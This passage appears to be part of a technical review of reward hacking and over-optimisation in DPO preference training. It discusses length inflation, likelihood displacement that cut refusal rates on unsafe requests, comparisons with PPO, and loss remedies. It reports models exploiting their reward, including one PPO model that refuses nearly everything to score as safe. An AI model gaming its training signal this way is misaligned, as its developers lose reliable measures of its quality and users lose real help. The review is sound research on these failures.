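The best-known exploit in DPO is producing longer responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study it, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. Raters slightly preferred longer text in both datasets. Chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a difference of about 8%. In the dialogues, the averages were 79.6 and 75.7, or about 5%.

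After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and well above the length of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The models had therefore learned to favour longer answers rather than just imitate the length of the chosen ones. Answers were longer when β was lower. According to Rafailov and colleagues, who summarise this work, answers kept getting longer throughout training, even after the win rate had stopped improving.

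Length also makes quality harder to measure, because GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher ratings when used as a judge. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13B models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. This bias probably doesn't explain the humps in the Pythia experiments, because if the models were writing longer summaries, it would have hidden part of the decline.

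Length does not fully explain over-optimisation either. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO loss and compared these models with ordinary DPO models trained at a higher β. In some pairs whose answers had the same average length, the model with the penalty had moved further from the reference model and had a higher win rate. Overall, length correlated only weakly with KL divergence. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the same penalty, quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the over-optimisation worse.

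In late 2025, *Olmo 3* still reported a bias towards length in unfiltered preference data. The Olmo team controlled for length during DPO and accepted lower benchmark scores at that stage. But the length-controlled model performed better after the reinforcement learning that followed, so choosing between the two models on their scores straight after DPO would have meant picking the worse one.

### The capacity hypothesis

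Rafailov and colleagues also asked how much of what a model learns from DPO is about length. For each model, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line through the origin:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = γ · length(y) + error

The R² of this fit is the share of the variation in the log ratio that length explains. It was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was tighter. The paper's hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity, either because it is small or because it must stay close to its reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

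This hypothesis is the main reason to worry that training fewer weights could make reward hacking worse, but some of the correlation with length would exist even if training had not favoured long answers. A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, and the terms are positive on average when the trained model generated the response, so longer responses tend to have larger totals. This effect should be stronger when the KL divergence is larger, so it can't explain why models on tight KL budgets depended more on length. It may, however, have contributed to the result for the 1B model, which moved furthest from its reference model.

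R² measures the share of a model's change that follows length, not how long its answers become. Park and colleagues found that answers were longest when β was low and the model was less constrained. R² can still be higher under a tight constraint, because the model changes less overall but more of that change is about length. If training fewer weights acts like a tight KL budget, the result might be a model that gives only slightly longer answers but has learned little else, a problem that average length alone would not reveal.

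### When a falling likelihood is harmless

DPO also tends to make chosen responses less likely, and their likelihood keeps falling with further training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports this for Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that had become less likely after one epoch, 99.99% became less likely still in the next, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss. The paper also tracks the likelihoods of ten chosen responses while Qwen2 0.5B trains on UltraFeedback for four epochs, and all ten fall steadily under DPO.

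Some of this fall follows from how developers prepare the reference model. They often fine-tune it on the chosen responses before DPO, so the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples,

average of log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side can't be positive, and it falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model. A model that starts out imitating the chosen responses can therefore hardly change without making them less likely on average. The approximation is worse if the chosen responses come from another source, such as a stronger model. (This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the KL penalty.)

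To find out whether the fall in likelihood does harm, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the likelihood of the chosen responses. The curve had the same hump as before. The win rate rose as the chosen responses lost probability, and dropped only after they had lost a certain amount. In this setting, some fall in likelihood accompanied learning, and preventing it altogether could have prevented the improvement too.

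Shi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with larger models. Win probability was highest when the likelihood of the chosen responses was neither very high nor very low. A curve with one peak fitted the results better than a straight line, with about 24% less error for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. The likelihood of chosen responses had no significant correlation with the length of the model's outputs, so the fall in likelihood is not just a side effect of longer answers.

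They also found that the best likelihood depends on the task. Models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with open-ended prompts early in training. Models with a higher likelihood did better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two tests of factual questions, where variety doesn't help because a question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" has one right answer.

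The same reasoning may explain DPO's trouble with mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier papers that found DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, most of the text that could gain it is wrong, whereas a good summary of a Reddit post can lose probability to many other good summaries.

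### When probability moves to the opposite answer

Whether the fall does harm therefore depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign when those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They began with the simplest case they could find, in which the model reads a statement and answers in one word whether it agrees. They first used ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts.

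| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Largest fall in preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

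When the two words had opposite meanings, the displacement was mostly harmless, because probability moved to variants such as "Yes" with a space in front of it, which means the same as "Yes". When they had similar meanings, probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning, so training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes".

The squeezing effect doesn't explain this result, because it cancels out at the first token where two responses differ, and here that token is the whole response. But the cancellation assumes that each token's logit can change independently. In a language model, the logits all come from one hidden vector h, a list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with h. Training on this pair moves h in the direction

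W_No − W_Never

where W_No and W_Never are the vectors for the two words. That changes the logit of every other token whose vector has a component in this direction.

An invented example shows how training can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how ordinary it is as an answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−1.5, −1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Training then moves h in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, 2). The first coordinate is positive because "Never" is less affirmative than "No". Adding this direction to h once raises the logit of "No" by 1.5 and that of "Yes" by 2.5, and lowers that of "Never" by 2.75. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.14 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "Never", "No" falls to 0.69 and "Yes" rises to 0.31. After three such steps, "Yes" has a probability of 0.77.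 The DPO loss falls throughout because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never".

The single-prompt experiments also show that displacement can occur without three causes researchers had proposed: limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, and the fine-tuning before DPO. An 8B model has more than enough capacity to learn one word for one prompt, and there were no other examples to interfere. Razin and colleagues saw similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning, and when they used IPO. The likelihood of the chosen responses can therefore fall without prior fine-tuning on them, though such fine-tuning makes a fall hard to avoid.

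*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives more weight to interference. One gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. A step on a whole batch of pairs, however, made many of the chosen responses less likely. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which came from a complete training run on single words rather than one step on full-length responses. In both cases, the damage comes from responses that the model represents in similar ways.

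### Predicting displacement from similarity

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. The model computes one hidden vector for each token of a response. Let S_w be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and S_l the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

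The dot product is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, so that lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The squared length of S_w represents the opposing effect, in which training raises the likelihood of the chosen response. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could adjust them directly, and replaces a set of coefficients with 1 because most of them were positive in practice. The result is therefore an approximation, and its usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are.

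Razin and colleagues tested this similarity score on UltraFeedback. They scored every pair, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, while in low-scoring pairs the chosen responses became more likely. The order was the same for OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these results, and neither did comparing only the last hidden vectors of the two responses. Two responses can share few words and still be similar in the way that predicts a loss of probability under DPO.

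In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden vectors from current models nearly always have a positive dot product with each other, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length in their safety experiments. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cautiously describes the result as evidence that similar pairs might contribute more to displacement than others. This caution seems right, since the score ranks pairs by how much displacement they cause but does not show whether the lost probability goes to harmful outputs.

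### A fall in refusals

To test whether displacement could do harm in a realistic setting, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model identified which responses were refusals, and these counted as better. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

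Training lowered the models' refusal rates, although it was meant to raise them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. Models often refuse less after training that rewards helpfulness, but refusal was the only goal of this training.

The cause was probably the similarity between the two responses in many pairs. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training then had to make one refusal less likely relative to another, much as it had with "Never" relative to "No", and probability moved to answers that complied. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. When Razin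 and colleagues kept only the pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate no longer fell.

This result complicates the advice to train on responses from the current model. The squeezing effect, one cause of displacement, is weaker for such responses because the model already assigns them fairly high probability. But two samples from one model are also more likely to resemble each other, which may increase displacement. The pairs in this experiment came from the same models that Razin and colleagues then trained.

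The experiment used small models and a narrow dataset. DPO has improved instruction following in many released models, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in general training. The risk is greater when a developer uses DPO to refine something the model already does well, because most pairs will then contain two similar, acceptable answers.

### A study that found no reward hacking

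*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that its models did not hack their reward. The experiment started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompts in UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses from the model, then used the reward model Skywork to pick the best of these and the original chosen response as the new chosen response. They trained the model on the new pairs, sampled again from the trained model, and trained once more. By Skywork's scores, the model after two rounds beat one trained on the original data on 58.6% of prompts.

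This process could easily lead to reward hacking because the same reward model selects the training data and scores the outcome, so the researchers also ran four standard benchmarks. The table gives the benchmark results as percentages.

| Benchmark | DPO on original data | One round of improved data | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
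| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.5 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes these scores as largely stable, which is fair for the first round, apart from TruthfulQA. But after the second round, all four scores are below the baseline, and IFEval has dropped by about 7.5 points. The paper's explanation covers the other three benchmarks but not IFEval. One would expect reward hacking to raise the reward model's score while the model gets worse at following instructions, but the drop could also be forgetting from the additional training. These results can't separate the two.

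The baseline weakens the test further because it had already been through three epochs of DPO. In the Pythia experiments, some models had passed their peak after a quarter of an epoch, so this baseline may have been over-optimised before the comparison began. The table would not show any damage that DPO had done to all three models. Benchmark scores for the model before DPO would have revealed it.

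The benchmarks also can't detect the exploits that other researchers had found in DPO. GSM8K checks only the final number, so a solution twice as long as necessary can still get full marks. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can lose most of its variety and fluency in open-ended writing without its score falling. None of the four benchmarks measures refusals. To test for these problems, the researchers would have needed to report the length and variety of the models' free-form answers and have people or an unrelated reward model judge them.

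## Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Over-optimisation is a reason to prefer RLHF to DPO only if RLHF suffers less from it. A direct test would use both methods to train models on the same preferences, with equal tuning, and compare the models' output at equal KL divergence from the reference model, because a model can exploit its training signal more as it moves further from the reference. Most published comparisons measure only the quality of the finished models, which can differ for many reasons besides over-optimisation.

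### DPO and PPO on the same tasks

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and scored the models' answers with a reward model that neither method had used in training. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Human raters preferred PPO's answer in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, and called the rest ties.

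The gap was widest in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch of DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. This shows how far DPO can damage a model, but not which method is more prone to exploiting a learned reward, because PPO's reward came from running programs against test cases and there was no reward model to exploit. PPO also learned from the model's own programs, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect ones.

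PPO's advantage depended on careful tuning. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised it to 44.4% by normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and three values of β. They compared final quality rather than quality at equal KL divergence. Because PPO's reference model moved, the same β did not hold both methods to the same starting point.

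The safety experiments come closer to testing reward hacking. Each pair of responses in the SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They then removed the pairs with two unsafe responses, and after that the pairs with two safe responses. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness scored relative to a released model called Beaver.

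| Training pairs | Method | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| All | PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| No pairs of two unsafe responses | DPO | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| No pairs of two unsafe responses | PPO | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | PPO | −8.04 | 94.9% |

In the last two rows, helpfulness no longer affected which response counted as better. The PPO model then often refused to answer, since a refusal is always safe. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and PPO lost more helpfulness than DPO. The comparison is rough because the DPO models started from a version with extra fine-tuning on safe responses and the PPO models apparently did not. The study's main comparison on this dataset isn't matched either, because it uses DPO scores for the most heavily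 filtered data and PPO scores for all pairs.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, matched the data more closely. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs as DPO. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

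PPO's safety advantage over DPO came almost entirely from one dataset, collected on the public website Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on it lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than one point. Both methods therefore learned a fault in the preferences, DPO more strongly, but a single dataset is weak evidence for a general difference.

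PPO does not always outperform DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports an experiment in which PPO did worse because it severely over-optimised its reward model. DPO avoided this failure because it had no reward model to exploit, but the paper also lists overfitting and a bias towards responses outside the data among DPO's weaknesses. Which method does better therefore depends partly on how exploitable the reward model is.

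### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in where their training responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in loss by using the IPO loss for all their models. The offline models trained on a fixed set of response pairs, while the online models trained on new pairs they sampled during training, with a preference model labelling the better response in each pair.

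A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters. It relabelled four public datasets, which were then used to train the offline models. The online models were trained using a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same labels, so neither group had better information about the golden model's preferences. Most of the language models had 770 million parameters. The golden model then judged the trained models' responses to 2,048 prompts.

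As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell for both the online and offline models, so online training does not prevent over-optimisation. But at a given KL divergence the online models generally had higher win rates, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The offline models had the advantage in tuning, because their results pool several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online models used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned for summarisation. This experiment is stronger evidence than the PPO comparisons because it controls for KL divergence, although the models were small and the loss was IPO rather than DPO.

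Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap. The most obvious is coverage, since an online model trains on a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline model on them. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset. Training on the same pairs in their original order would repeat the online run exactly, so the order must matter. In that order, the model trains on each pair while it is still likely to write such responses. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

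Even when the final online model generated both responses in each pair, which made the responses higher quality, offline training improved the starting model only slightly and left it performing far worse than the online model.

They also asked whether offline models did worse because they were poor at recognising the better response in a pair. Separate preference models were right on about 70% to 90% of their training pairs, and offline models on about 70% at best. But among offline models, accuracy had almost no relation to win rate, as in the Pythia experiments. The online models wrote better responses than the offline models, even though they identified the better response in the original pairs less than half the time.

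The fourth explanation is that the gap comes from losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair, which does not train on the rejected one. The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap than the IPO results suggest.

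Finally, they trained models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly, while the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data closed faster on two of the three tasks. Coverage is therefore a poor explanation for small models trained with IPO, but these experiments don't rule it out for larger ones.

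Offline training worked better with data close to the starting model. Pairs in which that model had written one of the responses gave better results than pairs from two later stages of an online run. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, which is weaker when the model already gives the rejected response a fairly high probability.

### DPO on freshly sampled pairs

Online DPO, which trains on pairs of responses generated by the current model, falls between standard DPO and RLHF. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares online DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The paper also tests semi-online DPO, which updates the copy of the model that writes the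 responses only every few steps.

All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the final answer, and for following instructions, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to user requests. The win rates include a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

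| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, but offline DPO did much worse. The two DPO methods used the same kinds of prompt and the same source of labels, so the most likely reason for the gap is the source of the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a gap. In a simplified linear setting, each improved model produces more informative pairs for the next round, so online DPO needs less data than offline DPO.

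Fresh pairs did not always help as much in Xu and colleagues' experiments. On dialogue, several rounds of DPO on the model's own responses raised the score from 0.611 to 0.678, still below PPO's 0.718. On introductory APPS problems, the same approach scored 34.2%, worse than the fine-tuned model. When the model found no correct program for a problem, the researchers used one from the dataset as the chosen response, so not all the training data came from the model.

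Sampling new responses during training also reintroduces a reward model that the trained model can exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers to user requests generally grew longer during online and semi-online training, which they attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. To limit this, they selected the checkpoint with the best reward after normalising for length. The win rates in the table therefore come from checkpoints chosen to limit this exploit, and the final checkpoints may have been worse.

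Online DPO on user requests lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. This could be forgetting rather than reward hacking, but the drop would not have been visible from the AlpacaEval scores alone. In the mathematics runs, answers sometimes became much too short, especially when the reference model stayed fixed. The study did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so it is mainly evidence about final quality.

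### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

Developers can also use DPO before reinforcement learning. As the Olmo 3 results showed, choices made during DPO can affect how well the later stage goes. In a workshop paper, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a higher β in DPO leads to more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. That would be surprising, because a higher β is supposed to keep the model closer to its reference model.

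They trained Qwen3-14B, using LoRA, on UltraFeedback with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each model online on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the share of correct answers served as the true measure of quality. At each step t, they defined the "Goodhart gap" as

G(t) = proxy(t) / |proxy(0)| − accuracy(t) / |accuracy(0)|

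where proxy(t) is the average reward model score. If that score doubles from a positive starting value while accuracy stays the same, the gap is 2 − 1 = 1. The measure of total damage is the area under the gap over the whole run, with negative gaps counted as zero. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05 from three runs. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.17, and the runs do not support the claim of statistical significance. They recommend in their appendix repeating each condition with at least three random seeds, but report only one value for each β.

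The measure is also unreliable because reward model scores have no natural zero, since only the differences between them affect the loss. If the average score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the first term of the gap rises from 1 to 11. If every score were 10 points higher, the same improvement would raise that term only from 1 to about 1.1. The three DPO models probably started with different average scores, so their ranking by damage might partly reflect which of them started closest to zero.

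Accuracy has a similar problem. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. The formula adds about 10⁻⁷ to each denominator to avoid division by zero, so a gap of that size would result if accuracy started at zero and then rose to about 36%. If this happened, almost every later step with a correct answer counted as zero damage, and the run's low total depends on a single bad evaluation at the start.

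Sahoo and colleagues also misread the mostly negative gap they report as evidence that the reward models overestimated performance. By their definition, a negative gap means that accuracy improved more than the reward model score, relative to where each began. Most of the training therefore showed no reward hacking by this measure, and the totals come from the steps where the gap was positive.

Even if the damage did rise with β, the experiment could not show that DPO was the cause. The penalty for moving away from the DPO model during online training also scaled with β, so the three runs differed in both the DPO and online training stages.

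The paper's measurements provide little support for the proposed mechanism, which assumes that a higher β lowers the entropy of the model's outputs. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three models. The paper's proposition states that entropy falls or stays the same as β rises, but the proof concludes that entropy rises or stays the same. The proof also leaves out the reference model's log-probabilities, so it holds only if the reference model gives every response the same probability.

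The paper's conclusion also states that a high β pushes responses away from the reward models' training data, which is the next step in the proposed mechanism, but the measured distance was smaller at high β. The three reward models disagreed more as β rose, with average standard deviations of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 at the three values tested, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more runs and a better measure. All three values of β were well above the 0.1 that Xu and colleagues used, so even if the results were replicated, they would be little evidence about common DPO settings.

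### Which differences experiments have observed

Tang and colleagues found that fresh samples had an advantage at equal KL divergence, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that they had an advantage in final quality. Experiments also show that DPO depends more than PPO on how well the data match the starting model. When Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 13B on APPS without fine-tuning it first, the DPO model solved 0.24% of the problems and the PPO model solved 13.8%. With fine-tuning first, the DPO model solved 12.8% and the PPO model solved 15.1%.

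There is weaker evidence that PPO outperforms DPO because of its KL penalty, as the mathematical arguments might suggest. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to zero, PPO's dialogue score fell from 0.718 to 0.705, still far above DPO's 0.611. Sampling and the reward model may matter more than the penalty in such runs, although choosing the best checkpoint on validation data also limits the damage from removing it.

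Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the original datasets became less likely during both offline and online training, though less sharply online. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in their mathematics runs, but they tracked responses that the model itself had recently written.

The claim that DPO favours unseen responses where PPO would not is still mostly theoretical. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions minimising the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods have different optimal models when an implicit assumption of the DPO derivation fails. Both proofs concern ideal solutions rather than what training finds. Xu and colleagues observed the difference in small networks with eight prompts and eight responses,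 where DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors, but PPO kept such responses unlikely. The same effect may explain DPO's meaningless programs on CodeContests, where a full language model was used, but that experiment did not track which responses became more likely as others lost probability.

None of these experiments compares DPO with PPO at equal KL divergence, so they do not show whether DPO exploits its training signal more than PPO does for the same amount of change.

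## Trials of changes to the loss or the data

Some remedies for reward hacking leave every weight trainable and change the loss or the preference data instead. Most of them target a single failure, such as overlong answers or poor coverage, and most add little compute to training. Restricting which weights are trained is worthwhile only if it prevents damage that these remedies do not.

Rashidinejad and Tian compared several of these remedies on the same data. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) or UltraFeedback (about 61,000). For each model and dataset, they tested both the existing pairs and new pairs sampled from the starting model, making eight settings. They designed one of the methods, POWER-DL, so their results are independent evidence only about the others. They measured win rates and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not KL divergence,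 so the comparison can't show which method gives the best quality for a given amount of change from the starting model.

### Length

Park and colleagues introduced length-regularised DPO, which subtracts α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective. Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the size of the penalty. Repeating the DPO derivation with this objective gives a reward of β log(π/π_ref) + α|y|, plus a term that cancels, so the loss becomes

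−log σ( β(u_w − u_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The extra term is then 1, and the factor that scales the gradient starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the factor starts at 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs where the longer response was chosen and more from pairs where the shorter one was chosen.

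Their comparison at equal length measured hacking itself, though the penalty left over-optimisation in place in the Pythia experiments.

The method did badly in the later comparison, but Rashidinejad and Tian may have applied it wrongly. They print the length term with a minus sign and list only positive values of α, which would strengthen the push towards longer answers. Their results fit this reading. With Llama 3 8B and the existing HelpSteer2 pairs, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval was about 15% for both DPO and the length-regularised version, but the length-controlled win rate was 18.5% for DPO and 11.0% for the regularised version. In all four Llama settings, the correction for length was less favourable to the regularised model than to the DPO model, as expected if its answers were longer. The minus sign could be only a misprint, but these scores are weak evidence against the method.

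SamPO and LD-DPO change how the loss weights tokens. A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response can contribute more to the margin simply because it has more terms. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, and sums only over those. LD-DPO keeps all the tokens but multiplies the terms beyond the shorter response's length by a number between 0 and 1.

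For example, suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1. The difference u_w − u_l is then 20 − 10 = 10, although the model has not learned to distinguish the responses. The difference is 10 − 10 = 0 with SamPO, and 15 − 10 = 5 with LD-DPO and a multiplier of 0.5.

Both methods remove the length bias that comes from summing log-probabilities over tokens, but not the raters' preference for long answers. If the chosen responses are usually longer because they include more caveats or examples, the model can still learn to add more of these. A higher length-controlled win rate would therefore not be enough to show that SamPO or LD-DPO prevents hacking. Showing that would require comparing quality at equal length, as Park and colleagues did.

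### Falling likelihood of chosen responses

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability below its starting value:

−log σ( β( u_w − u_l − λ · max(0, −u_w) ) )

In the earlier example, one model changed the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by +10 and −10, and the other by −5 and −25, but both had a DPO loss of 0.127. With the penalty at λ = 5, the first model's loss is unchanged and the second's rises to 0.97. The penalty makes it harder to reach a low loss while the chosen response becomes less likely, but does not rule it out, because the second model could still get back to 0.127 by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 50 instead of 25, without making the chosen response any more likely.

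DPO-Positive's penalty may also act partly as a stronger KL constraint. A model already fine-tuned on the chosen responses can hardly change without making them less likely, so almost any change incurs the penalty, including changes that accompany better answers.

A simpler remedy adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses to the DPO loss:

−log σ( β(u_w − u_l) ) − λ log π(y_w|x)

Lowering the probability of the rejected response does not reduce the second term. In the example, moving from the first model to the second increases that term by 15λ. If λ is 0.01, the increase is 0.15, which is more than the 0.127 saved by reducing the DPO part of the loss to zero. If λ is 0.005, the increase is 0.075, which a reduction in the DPO part could offset.

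Razin and colleagues tested the supervised term in their refusal experiment, where ordinary DPO had made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Adding the term prevented this drop, but filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates more than the term did. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the drop.

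The refusal experiment measures the harm directly, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark gain. The filter had to discard most of the data, though. Results were similar when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when it kept more.

Filtering also changed what the data trained the model to do, because it favoured pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which train refusal most directly. A developer with refusal labels could select those pairs without computing any score. The score would be more useful where no such labels exist, such as in general dialogue, but the experiment did not test whether filtering improves answers there.

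In the comparison by Rashidinejad and Tian, DPO with the supervised term had a lower length-controlled win rate than plain DPO in seven of the eight settings, usually by one to three points. This drop could be acceptable if the model keeps abilities that plain DPO would damage.

### Poor coverage and the χ² penalty

When data cover some responses poorly, a cautious method should distrust high estimated rewards for them. χ²-regularised preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for a response. The loss is

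−log σ( clip[ βφ(ρ_w) − βφ(ρ_l) ] ), where φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ

DPO uses only log ρ. Clipping keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is a limit on the reward, so a pair stops affecting the model once its margin reaches 2R.

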